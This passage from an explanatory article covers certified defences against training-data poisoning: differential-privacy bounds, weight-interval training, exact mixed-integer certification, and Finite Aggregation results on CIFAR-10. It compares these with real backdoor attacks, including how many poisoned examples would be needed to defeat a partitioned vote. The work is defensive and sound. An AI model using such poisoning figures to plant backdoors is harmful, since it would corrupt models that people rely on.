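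$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(B) \in S] + \delta$$

Let S be the models that misclassify a certain item, and take δ = 0 for simplicity. With ε = 1, each poisoned example can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most e, or about 2.7, so five can multiply it by at most e⁵, or about 148. If clean training would get the item wrong once in 1,000 runs, five poisoned examples can raise the chance of an error to at most 14.8%. At a clean error rate of one in 100 runs, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

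A smaller ε gives a stronger bound. With ε = 0.1, it takes 50 poisoned examples to reach the same factor of 148. But a smaller ε generally requires more random noise in training, which lowers accuracy. The bound is a worst case, so an actual attack with five examples may achieve much less.

### Bounding the training process itself

An owner who wants a single model, rather than the many that partitioning uses, can try to calculate every set of weights that training could produce under attack. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues do this by storing a range for each weight instead of a single value. At every training step, they work out the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted change to the data could cause, and widen the range to match. If every combination of weights within the final ranges gives the same prediction, that prediction is certified.

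An arbitrary poisoned example could have an enormous gradient, so training has to cut every example's gradient off at some limit κ. Suppose each step uses 100 examples, up to two of them poisoned, with κ = 1 and a gradient of 0.2 from each clean example. The average gradient then lies between

$$\frac{98 \times 0.2 - 2}{100} = 0.176 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{98 \times 0.2 + 2}{100} = 0.216$$

With a step size of 0.1, the range for this weight grows by 0.004 at each step. After 1,000 steps it is at least 4 wide, while most weights in a typical network lie between −1 and 1. In the real calculation the range grows faster, because uncertainty about the weights adds uncertainty to the next gradients. The calculation also allows for the worst possible poisoned examples for each weight separately, although no single set of examples could be the worst for all the weights.

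Sosnin and colleagues report that the calculation usually adds less than twice the ordinary training time. The main obstacle to using it on larger networks is that the ranges can become too wide to certify anything, rather than the computing time. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and they were weaker with the usual loss for several classes than with the usual loss for two. Each certificate applies to one choice of starting weights, data order and training settings.

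The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) can avoid this looseness on very small problems. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some variables can only be 0 or 1, such as whether the attacker changes a given example. A general-purpose solver searches for the most damaging attack and for a proof that no other attack does more damage, and the certificate is exact if the solver finishes.

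Sosnin and colleagues ran all their experiments on a model with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only if the attack flipped five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger attacks, the solver still produced a valid limit on the damage, but not an exact one. Earlier methods based on ranges certified 0% accuracy in the same experiments. Sosnin and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept that can help improve faster methods, and it is far from certifying an image classifier.

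### Certified numbers and real attacks

The smallest backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 described earlier used five poisoned images. Finite Aggregation certifies 61% of test images against an attacker who adds five images to the training set, and 50% against one who alters five existing images, because each alteration counts as two changes. These percentages are for test images without a trigger, and the certificate does not cover changes to the input. The trigger pattern in the five-image attack itself pushed images towards the attacker's class, so adding it to an image could narrow or reverse the vote even with clean training data.

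Certificates cover larger attacks poorly or not at all. Each altered image counts as two changes, so an attacker who alters 25 images makes 50 changes. Finite Aggregation certified at best about 16% of test images against 50 changes, with a clean accuracy of 56%. Stronger augmentation roughly doubled the number of certified changes at similar accuracy, which would put the share nearer 30%. The gradient matching attack altered 500 images, or 1,000 changes, but even splitting the training data into 500 parts can never certify a prediction against more than 250 changes.

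An attack outside the certified range may still fail, because one poisoned example rarely controls a whole model. In the linear backdoor example, planting the backdoor took five poisoned examples. If 50 such models vote and all of them are right before the attack, the attacker has to plant the backdoor in 26, which takes 130 poisoned examples. The certificate for the same vote covers at most 25. Partitioning may therefore give some protection against attacks that need a near-constant number of examples per model, but measuring how much would require an experiment that includes adaptive attacks.

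An owner who knows where the data came from could also state the guarantee in terms of suppliers instead of examples. If all the data from one supplier goes into the same part, then by the same proof a malicious supplier can change at most one vote, however many examples it poisons. A certificate of 9 would then cover up to nine malicious suppliers. The owner would need many suppliers of similar size and a way to stop one attacker from registering as several suppliers.
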